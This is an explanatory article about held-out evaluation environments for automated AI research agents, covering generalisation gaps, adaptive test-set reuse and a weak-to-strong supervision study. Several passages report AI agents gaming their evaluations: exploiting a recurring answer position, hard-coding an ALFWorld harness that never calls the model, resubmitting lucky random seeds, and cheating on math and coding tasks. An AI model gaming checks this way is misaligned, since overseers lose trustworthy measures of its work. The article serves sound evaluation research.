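# Held-out evaluation environments for automated research: testing whether discovered improvements carry over to deployment

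## What a held-out evaluation environment is and why a search needs one

A held-out evaluation environment is a test setting, with its own data, tasks, models or conditions, that had no influence on the search for the method under test. It extends the old machine learning practice of training a model on some examples and testing it on others. This practice matters more now that there are automated researchers, AI agents that propose methods, run experiments and use the results to choose what to try next. An automated researcher may try hundreds of methods against one scoring rule, and the top-scoring method does not always work best in deployment.

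### One turn of the loop

Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a typical loop in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small language models out of failings such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief). On each turn, an agent reads a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranks a few ideas and writes up the top one as a short paper. A monitoring model checks the code. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and submits it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator's score goes on the leaderboard, and the next turn begins. Five agents worked on each failing in parallel for up to 48 hours.

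In this case, a method's score was the headroom it closed, meaning its improvement over the model's starting score divided by the largest improvement possible. The evaluator took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that didn't improve every benchmark scored zero overall. A pass-or-fail gate also rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, whatever their main score.

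Most such systems use hill-climbing, which means they repeatedly propose a change, train with it, score the result, and keep the change only if it raises the score. Few of the many attempts succeed. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another's code for eight days, and the loop kept seven of the 99 proposed rewrites.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) formalises the worry about this process. After T turns, the agent reports its best model and that model's error on the validation data, the examples that supplied the feedback. The quantity of interest is the model's true error, which is its average error over all the cases the same source could produce. Because each turn depends on earlier feedback, the agent can fit those particular examples, and the reported error can then fall well below the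 true error. The generalisation gap is the difference between the score that guided a search and the score outside it.

### Keeping an evaluation out of the loop

An evaluation can become part of the search even when the agent cannot see the answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues withheld all test labels from their agents and scored submissions on a remote server, but allowed unlimited submissions. Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. The researchers concluded that their test set had in effect become a validation set.

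The stricter rule is that held-out results must not influence the search. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a search for cheaper ways to run AI agents, runs the held-out evaluation only after the candidate is final, never returns the results to the search, and rejects a candidate that fails without trying to repair it. A repair would use the failure as feedback, so the next candidate would be partly shaped by the held-out results.

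Data can therefore serve four purposes, and using one set for two of them causes problems. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enters data-science competitions and uses separate data for each purpose. The agents train on 80% of the labelled data. Another 10% supplies the scores that guide the search, but the agents never see its labels. The last 10%, the selection set, is used only to choose which result to submit. The final test uses the competition's own test data, which have not influenced any decision, including the choice of what to report.

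A set used to choose among methods is not a final test, even if the search never touched it, because picking the highest of several scores favours methods that happened to do well on that set. Chen and colleagues took the leading methods from the leaderboard and chose the one that scored best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They describe that benchmark as a validation set for this choice. For the test, they used Petri, a tool with which one model invents scenarios and probes another over several turns of conversation. Srikanth and colleagues face the same issue when revising the agent itself. The agent never saw its private grade, but that grade determined which rewrites were kept, so they turned to four outside benchmarks for evidence that the gains were general.

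### Why an environment is more than a dataset

An environment includes a dataset, which is a collection of examples, and also fixes the model that a method trains or runs on, the form of the tasks, the computing budget, the scoring rule and the surrounding software. A method's gain can depend on any of these.

The effect of a training technique can reverse when the model and data change. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters on pictures in ten classes, then one with 22 million parameters on pictures in a hundred classes. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small setting and raised it by 0.77 in the large one. Label smoothing, which softens the correct answers during training, also went from slightly harmful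 to slightly helpful. The agent carried its old settings over without comment and rechecked them only when a person told it to. The model and data changed together, so the reversal cannot be attributed to either one alone. Testing on new pictures from the original ten classes would not have revealed it.

The computing budget is just as easy to overlook. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code around a fixed model. A rewritten harness may score higher simply because it runs the model ten times on the same question and takes a majority vote. To check for this, they gave the original harness as much computation as the new one. For one model on CREATE, a benchmark of creative association, the extra computation alone reproduced the entire gain.

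The results of a search also depend on who computes the score. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the agents' own validation procedures with a fixed, hidden one on the same competitions, the average leaderboard percentile rose by 13.0 points after 24 hours of search and by 18.4 points after 72 hours.

Even the surrounding software can change a result. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. Its copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so an agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another is more likely to fail them.

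### How much to hold out

In the same 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general an agent's intended use, the more the held-out material should differ from what the developers worked with. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks by the level of generality each seemed intended to test, then checked whether each held out the kind of material appropriate to that level.

| Intended use | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
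|---|---|---|
| One task under stable conditions | New examples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | New tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Many domains | New domains | 0 of 2 |

The count was generous because a benchmark could pass with only a stated plan to add a suitable held-out set. Seven benchmarks had no held-out set and no indication that one would be added.

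Their main case shows why the level matters. An agent called STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8% of tasks completed, more than double the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. It used hand-written routines for the benchmark's own tasks. For instance, it opened a user's profile on the Reddit copy by adding a fixed ending to the web address. That trick would still work on new examples of the same task, but it would break if the site changed its address format, and it would be useless on an unfamiliar website. STeP's developers had set out to solve known tasks, so the design was sensible for their purpose. But the leaderboard would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of skill on the web at large.

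Later work on automated researchers uses held-out tests at several of these levels. For power seeking, Chen and colleagues reserved unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. For hallucination they used a different dataset, and for prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the material a model reads) they used a different task format, in which the model operates tools. They also repeated the training on models up to 4.7 times larger. The 2024 scheme does not cover this last step because it grades the tasks an agent meets, and a training method also has to work with new models and new budgets.

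### The three parts of a gain

Suppose a search reports that a method gained G points. Let s be the average gain the method would show on an endless supply of fresh examples from the search environment, and d the gain it would show in deployment. Then

G = d + (s − d) + (G − s).

The first term is the improvement people want. The second, s − d, is specific to the search environment, so it is perfectly repeatable there but absent in deployment. The third is luck. Luck is as likely to lower as to raise the score of a method chosen in advance, but it mostly raises the score of the best of many methods, because that method was chosen for its high score.

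Suppose a search tries 150 methods, none of which has any effect, and each score has a random error of 2 points (one standard deviation). That is roughly the error on a test of 600 yes-or-no questions when the model gets half of them right. Hu and Tang (2026) give the relevant theory in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The highest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. For K = 150 the figure is about 2.65. The best-scoring method will therefore appear to beat the baseline by about 5.3 points on average, even though its expected gain on fresh questions is zero.

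Real searches usually contain some methods that work, which reduces the overstatement. In Hu and Tang's model, the winner's score exceeds its true effect by (1 − h²)σκ, where σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is the multiplier just described, and h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between methods. If the 150 methods also differed in true effect by a standard deviation of 2 points around zero, the winner would look about 7.5 points better, and half of that would be real. The model assumes that errors are normal and independent, apart from any error that all the candidates share, so it gives the rough size of the overstatement, not a correction for a particular result.

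Hu and Tang observed this effect when they had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, repeatedly rewrite an instruction that already worked well. With only 16 test items to guide the choice, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two text-classification tasks, but accuracy on 600 held-out items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8. These are averages over four runs, but their direction matches the theory. The retest also needs to be large. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

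Suppose the search environment in the example also contains a shortcut. The correct option in its multiple-choice questions tends to be the third one, and one of the 150 methods teaches the model to favour the third option. This method gains 10 points in the search environment and nothing anywhere else, so it will nearly always win the search. The table compares its average gains with those of a lucky winner and of a method that is really worth 10 points.

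| What won the search | Score in the search | Fresh questions, same source | Different environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| The shortcut | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A real improvement | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Testing on fresh questions from the same source exposes a method that won by luck, but not one that exploits a shortcut, because the new questions have the same flaw that makes the shortcut work. Telling the shortcut from a real improvement requires an environment built differently, with the answer options in another order.

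Ding and colleagues found almost exactly this shortcut. On a mathematics benchmark called LiveMath, different search systems independently learned to exploit a recurring correct answer choice. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the harness for one small model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% success on the search tasks without calling the model. It used a fixed list of 47 objects and their likely locations. Of the five harnesses that the same search system evolved for ALFWorld, only one scored below its starting point on held-out tasks, even though such shortcuts produced at least 93% of each one's gain on the search tasks. Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and search system with significant gains, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average and extra computation 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on general improvement, since some shortcuts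 may have escaped detection and the scores come from the search tasks.

A single held-out score often does not show why a gain seen in validation has shrunk or disappeared. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, froze the results of several searches and scored each once on test labels that the search had never read. In one suite of tasks, changes to the model improved on the baseline by 4.1% in validation and 0.3% on the test, which fits luck in selection. In another, adding training data from outside sources changed performance by +2.2% in validation and −1.9% on the test, which looks more like a mismatch between the added data and the test cases. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on what the researchers knew about each search, since the two test scores alone would not have distinguished them.

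Testing a method in a different environment can expose only the shortcuts that do not work there. The method may also fail there for reasons that would never arise in deployment.

Researchers disagree about how much a held-out environment can show, and there are four main views. One is that researchers can safely reuse a hidden test set many times, because ordinary research overfits to it very little. Another is that tests from familiar sources are too easy, so a method must also succeed in an entirely new setting. Some researchers put more weight on the search itself and expect gains to transfer when the search required good results on varied tasks. Others doubt that any measurable test can validate certain kinds of research, particularly where people cannot reliably judge the answers. The views differ on whether automated gains survive a change of task, model size or training budget, whether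 an environment can stay hidden from the search, and how closely it must resemble deployment.

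## The view that a hidden test set can safely be reused

The most reassuring of the four views is that an ordinary hidden test set is enough if it is large, the agents never see its labels, and one fixed program computes every score. An automated researcher can then supposedly query the set hundreds of times and still end with a score close to the truth. Statistical theory allows for much larger errors, so the case for reuse is largely an explanation of why such errors are rare in practice.

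### How repeated queries can spoil a test set

Testing many methods is not a problem in itself. Suppose a researcher writes down k methods before seeing any score, then measures the error rate of each on n test examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured error rates lie within

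√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the true ones. The number of methods enters only through its logarithm, so extra methods cost little. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 1.9 percentage points for one method and 3.3 points for a thousand.

An automated researcher designs each method after seeing how the earlier ones scored, rather than fixing them all in advance. This is adaptive reuse, and the guarantee no longer applies. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this. A contestant has to predict 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels and knows nothing about them. The contestant submits many lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. The vote combines the lists' slight advantages over chance on the hidden labels. After a thousand submissions, a normal approximation puts the combined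 list's apparent accuracy at about 61%, although it would score 50% on new labels.

The false gain from this attack grows as √(k/n), much faster than the logarithm in the formula above. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack against the scoring rule of Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions and reports scores to about five decimal places. The combined list's leaderboard score was badly inflated, while its accuracy on 8,000 other labels stayed near chance.

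The theory of adaptive data analysis is about how to keep answers accurate when each query can depend on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues set out its main results in 2015. As Blum and Hardt summarise them, suitable procedures can keep the error from growing quickly with the number of queries, but the strongest ones take too long to run. Results by Hardt, Steinke and Ullman show that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no efficient procedure can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries on a test set of n examples.

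### Limiting what each answer reveals

Blum and Hardt avoid the hardness result by requiring a leaderboard to be accurate only about the best score so far, not about every submission's score. Their mechanism, the Ladder, compares each new submission with the current best. If the new one is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Most random guesses therefore get the same reply, so the contestant can't use the replies to choose which guesses to combine.

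The proof works by limiting the number of different sequences of feedback a contestant could receive. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, and every published improvement lowers the best one by at least the margin η, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements. The times and new scores of these improvements fully describe the feedback. There are few enough possible sequences that Hoeffding's inequality can cover every method that any of them could lead to. With a suitable margin, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2), even when contestants fix all their methods in advance.

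The margin is hard to choose in practice, so they also offer a version that sets it automatically. A submission becomes the new best only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between their scores. They reran a Kaggle competition on photo quality under this rule, with 1,785 submissions scored on 3,600 public examples. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary competition. It is weaker evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the original leaderboard had hardly overfitted.

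Two follow-up papers found limits of the Ladder that matter for automated researchers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when a contestant has M accounts, the Ladder needs about M/ε³ examples to keep its error within ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. If ten agents each had their own Ladder and shared what they learned, the test set would have to be about ten times as large for the same guarantee. Using a single Ladder for the whole team would avoid this increase. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

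Blum and Hardt suggest that a scientist who consults the test set only to see whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect already following the Ladder. If most scientists work this way, they should have overfit to heavily used benchmarks less than the worst case allows.

### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. They then ran a wide range of published models on the new test sets.

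Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than chance could explain with sets of that size. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test set was worth about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older technique fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, so the best model's lead grew from 12.8 points to 22.4. Overfitting to the old test sets could also lower accuracy on new images, but then the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained little or nothing over older ones on those images.

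Harder images alone would widen such a lead, since a model close to 100% accuracy has few borderline images that it could start getting wrong. Recht and colleagues found direct evidence that difficulty was the main cause. Crowd workers had looked at grids of candidate images and picked those that showed a given object. The researchers used the same pool of candidates to build three ImageNet test sets. All three had correct labels, but they differed in how often the workers had picked each image.

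| Average share of workers who picked the image | Change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of data cleaning could thus produce or remove the whole drop. The experiment also cannot rule out that overfitting from reuse inflated all the models' scores by the same amount, because this would not change the ranking or the slopes. Ruling it out would take a test set from exactly the same distribution, and nobody had kept one back for these benchmarks.

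Kaggle splits each competition's test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores stay secret until the end. The split is usually random, so a difference between the two scores is a fairly clean measure of adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

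They found little overfitting. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was mostly within 2 points, and either was about as likely to be higher. Of the five competitions with larger differences, one had a non-random split, three had very small test sets, and one had recordings from only seven people. The strongest evidence may come from a speech recognition competition that received 24,263 submissions and scored them publicly on only 3,171 examples. The top tenth of its submissions did no worse on the private part than on the public one.

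A finer analysis found some signs of overfitting. Gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce most often among the top submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public scores. The analysis treats submissions as independent, but many contestants use the same software libraries, so it may overstate how unusual the gaps are. In the most popular competitions, the gaps among the top submissions were at most about 1 point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, likewise finds that public and private scores generally rise together, with considerable variation.

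Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse, based on the accuracy competitions. Some prominent tests are far smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. For 10,000 methods and 100 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 25 points, even without any adaptation to earlier scores. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

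Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why the larger benchmarks held up, and find little evidence to choose between them. The first is Blum and Hardt's idea that scientists follow the Ladder without intending to. The second is that the usual training procedure produces only a narrow range of models. The contestant in the attack could submit any list of labels, but training a neural network in the standard way on a fixed training set leaves far less room to match the quirks of a particular test set. The CIFAR-10 networks made many of the same errors, which is consistent with this second explanation.

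### How much of the validation data ends up in the method

Experimenters can erase an AI agent's memory, but not a human researcher's, to find out how much of a result depended on the test scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to measure how much information a method takes from the validation data. They tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting people's incomes from census data.

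The experiment has three roles. An explorer repeatedly changes a training script and receives a validation score for each model, for up to several hundred turns. Each time it reaches a new best score, a compressor reads the explorer's notes and code and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments). Finally, a reproducer, which is a fresh agent, receives this description and the training data. It has no access to the validation data, the explorer's code or the search history, and it is instructed not to tune anything. Information about the validation set can therefore reach the reproducer's model only through the description.

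One complete description for an image classifier lists a family of networks, the layer width, the optimiser and a few settings, and specifies no data augmentation. The explorers reached 41 new bests across the eight tasks. Reproducers given 32-token descriptions came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, on 38 of them, and the three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-standard choices still worked when its description was cut to 16 tokens but failed at eight, which left out details such as the batch size. Reproducers given a blank description only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the better results depended on the descriptions.

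A short description limits overfitting for the same reason that the Ladder does. Let M be the set of all descriptions within the token limit. Someone fixes this limit before anyone looks at the validation data, and each description leads to one particular model once the training data and random seeds are also fixed. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to all of these models together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every one lies within

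√( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true error, where |M| is the number of possible descriptions. However cleverly the explorer searched, it could only pick a member of a set that the guarantee already covered.

Taken literally, the formula gives a weak guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a limit of 32 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely even though the compressor writes in a narrow technical shorthand. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model. The explorer's model might still be overfitted, although it is hard to see how overfitting could explain a score that a fresh agent matches without the validation data.

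A separate experiment gives tighter guarantees that apply to the explorer's own model. The explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, not its numerical score, which is a one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, explorers with this feedback did as well on untouched data as explorers who saw full scores, or slightly better. The exact scores evidently contributed little to the search, because the agents were mostly choosing between strategies that differed enough for a yes or no to show which was better.

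The margin again comes from counting possible histories. Suppose the search may make T queries. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to compare it with. By the time of the j-th improvement, the other j − 1 must have happened somewhere among the remaining T − 1 queries, which allows at most N = C(T − 1, j − 1) histories, where C counts the ways to choose. The margin at that point is

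√( ln(2N/δⱼ) / (2n) ),

where δⱼ is the share of the total error probability set aside for the j-th improvement. In the paper's example there are 5,000 validation examples, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, and the 5% error probability is divided equally among the seven. The table gives the margin at four points in such a search.

| Improvements so far | Possible histories | Margin on either side |
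|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

Allowing for fourteen million possible histories only doubles the margin. If the explorer had seen exact accuracies, each of the 50 replies could have taken any of 5,001 values, and the same counting argument would give a margin of about 21 points. A sharper inequality for classification tasks reduced the actual margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. In all five classification tasks, the gap between validation and untouched data was within the margin, ranging from 0.0 to 1.9 points. The guarantee requires the researchers to fix the numbers of queries and improvements before the search starts, so it does not cover an open-ended search that stops when the results look good.

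If short descriptions filter out overfitting, overfitted results should fail to reproduce. Bertran and colleagues tested this by making overfitting easy. They put the validation examples and labels in the explorers' workspace and told them to maximise validation performance above all else. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels that would reward memorisation. The explorers then trained on the validation data. For 38 of 102 new best results, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data.

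Fresh reproducers with 128-token descriptions fell short of the explorer by more than 5% on all 38 of these. They also fell short by that much on six of the other 64, so the check had no misses and a false alarm rate of 9%. The result supports the theory, but the overfitting was blatant, and the reproducers could not have copied the trick because they had no validation data and were instructed to ignore any advice to use it. An agent that overfits gradually, through hundreds of small choices guided by scores alone, would be harder to detect. The experiments with ordinary score feedback did not produce such an agent.

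### Overfitting or noisy scoring

The best-known evidence against reuse by automated researchers is Meta's *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025), which ran agents for 24 hours on each of 22 Kaggle competitions. The agents scored their candidates by five-fold cross-validation, training five times and testing each time on a different fifth of the data. At the end, the system submitted the candidate with the best validation score. Submitting the one with the best test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search algorithm. This was a large loss, given that the best agent won medals in 47.7% of runs, and the paper attributes it to systematic overfitting.

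However, that comparison overstates the damage. Picking the candidate with the best test score exploits luck in the test set, just as picking the one with the best validation score exploits luck in the validation set, so some gap would appear even if the search had not overfitted.

An overlapping team returned to the question in 2026 with a system called AIRA2. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that inconsistent scoring was the cause. When agents design their own validation, each candidate may face a different random split of the data, and one that draws an easy split looks better than it is. Bugs are worse, because a mistake in the scoring code can give a candidate a perfect score that no sound candidate can beat, so the search keeps building on the flawed one.

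They first reproduced the problem. When agents reported their own scores, the average leaderboard position was the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72, so two more days of search brought no improvement. Then they introduced the protocol described earlier, with a fixed split, hidden labels, external scoring and a separate selection set. Under it, the average position rose from the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours to the 76.0th after 72. These averages imply slightly larger benefits than the 13.0 and 18.4 points quoted earlier, which come from the paper's text.

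The agents could still have been overfitting to the search scores, with the separate selection set accounting for the improvement. So the researchers also checked what would have happened if they had chosen the final submission by search score, which the agents had spent three days trying to raise. Test performance still improved throughout the run and was only marginally lower than with the untouched selection set. If the agents had been memorising the search data, choosing by search score would have given steadily worse results. Even choosing with knowledge of the test scores would have added only about 4 percentile points after 24 hours, and slightly less after 72.

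This is good evidence that noise caused most of the earlier decline. It does not show which part of the new protocol mattered most, because the fixed split, hidden labels and external scoring were introduced together. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

Results from more recent agents are similar. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026), agents work on 29 open-ended research tasks for 24 hours each. They can submit as often as they like, and they see a validation score each time. Whenever a submission sets a new validation record, the benchmark also scores it on a sealed test that the agents never see. Average performance on the sealed test kept rising throughout the 24 hours, although in individual runs a new validation record sometimes came with a lower test score. Models that submitted more often did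 not do noticeably better or worse on the sealed test. Bespoke Labs also measured how far sealed-test performance lagged behind validation performance, and cautioned that such a gap does not prove overfitting, since the test cases may be harder.

Averages can hide bad cases, though. Bertran and colleagues cite Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), who carried out a large reanalysis of hyperparameter searches, which tune training settings automatically. They found that overfitting to the validation scores, which they call overtuning, is common but usually mild. In some severe cases, the chosen settings generalised worse than the defaults or the first settings tried. A team that relies on reuse would be wise to compare the final method with its starting point on untouched data. One such comparison would reveal most of the severe cases and take few resources compared with the search.

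The failures described in the previous section show where this view is weakest. Wen and colleagues' agents resubmitted one method from many random starting points, which resembles Blum and Hardt's attack much more than it resembles trying new strategies. Hu and Tang's largest false gains came from choosing on 16 examples. Reuse looks safe when the test set is large and the search tries substantially different ideas, but much less safe when the set is small or agents learn to exploit lucky scores. It also depends on the labels staying hidden, which is difficult when agents can search their surroundings for them.

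### What a test from the same source leaves out

The main objection to this view is that these results show that gains carry over to new examples from the source used in the search, but not whether they carry over when the task, the population or the model changes. The public and private parts of a Kaggle test set usually come from one random split. Bertran and colleagues divided a single pool of data in the same way for most of their tasks, and AIRA2's search and selection sets are random portions of one training set.

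In the earlier breakdown of a reported gain, a well-run hidden test set removes G − s, the part due to luck, but leaves s − d, the part specific to the search environment. Compression does not remove this second part. The shortcut "Prefer the third answer option" is well under 32 tokens, and a fresh reproducer could follow it and recover the entire gain. One-bit feedback would also reward the shortcut, because it does raise the score. The guarantees still hold, since they concern the method's true error on the source of the validation data, where the shortcut works.

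The defenders' own evidence shows that small changes in the data can lower scores. Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet images from the same website and a similar period and repeated the labelling procedure, yet the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Roelofs and colleagues draw the same lesson from the Kaggle competitions whose test data were not split randomly into public and private parts. They conclude that differences between development data and later data may be a more pressing problem than reuse, and they question whether limiting the number of test queries helps much.

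Reusing a test set is easier to defend when the goal is to choose between two methods, because knowing which is better then matters more than knowing the exact accuracy of either. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, the models kept their order on the new images even though their scores changed, so a team that had picked its classifier on the old ImageNet images would have picked a good one for the new images too. But the new images came from nearly the same source, and each model ran on them without retraining. A training method has to work again with different data and often with a different model. With the mixup technique described earlier, even the order reversed between the small setting and the large one.

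How much the objection matters depends on what the method is for. Some deployments draw their cases from the same source as the test set. For example, a company that wants a better classifier for a steady stream of similar documents can learn most of what it needs from a large hidden sample of recent ones. But a laboratory that tunes a training method on small models for use on large ones cannot rely on a hidden test set in this way, however carefully it guards the labels.

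## The view that a method must be tried in an entirely new setting

Some researchers propose a stricter test for methods whose gains must carry over to new models and data. Such a method must succeed on tasks and data that were not used to develop it. Much of the evidence comes from an April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, which is the best-documented case of an automated gain that failed to reach production. Many accounts of the study confuse two different methods, which makes the failure look more conclusive than it was.

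### Weak teachers and strong students

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when the only labels come from a less capable one. This mirrors a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study it today because they have the correct answers, which they withhold from the strong model during training and then use to measure how well it learned.

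The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (A − W) / (S − W).

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and A is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. If W were 60% and S were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would correspond to an accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%. Dividing by the gap between W and S magnifies noise when the gap is small. A one-point error in A shifts the PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.20 if the gap is 5 points.

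The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the teacher did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours. Using small models made a long search practical, but the results might not apply to a much larger model.

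The researchers built three sets of tasks in which each question had two possible answers. Each set had an ordinary test split and an out-of-distribution split, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data.

| Task | Question for the model | Training and ordinary test data | Out-of-distribution test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Which of two replies is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
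| Mathematics | Is this solution correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

The team worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, so that a model couldn't guess the label from a problem's difficulty. The agents still found so many ways to cheat on the mathematics and coding tasks that the team ran the main search on chat alone and kept the other two for testing transfer.

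### What the search achieved

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four approaches from earlier papers. The simplest trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and a variant used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third drew labels from the strong model's own untrained judgements. The fourth trained the strong model to write critiques to help the teacher judge. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat.

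Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own sandbox, and all shared a forum and a code store. They submitted predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction, and none had a fixed workflow. After five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

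The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked far more hours. The agents' figure is also the highest of many scores on the same test data, so it probably includes some luck. These advantages make the margin over human researchers uncertain, but they probably don't explain all of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

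Wen and colleagues also checked whether the agents were just adding more and more tricks, which could be a sign of overfitting. They had Claude rate the complexity of each method's code, and counted lines of code and pseudocode. Complexity rose with PGR early in the search, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This is mildly reassuring about overfitting to individual test examples, but it does little to rule out shortcuts in the data, because a shortcut can be very simple.

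### From chat to mathematics and code

The closest test of transfer was the chat test data. The student never trained on these examples, and some came from different benchmarks than the training data. Wen and colleagues report that the agents' ideas generalised well to them. But scores on these same examples had guided the search, so the 0.97 does not show how well the ideas work on data the search had not used.

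The mathematics and coding tasks were a more independent test. The team applied the two best methods from the chat search to both tasks, retuning their settings but not adding or removing any components. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method, which had scored 0.97 on chat, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

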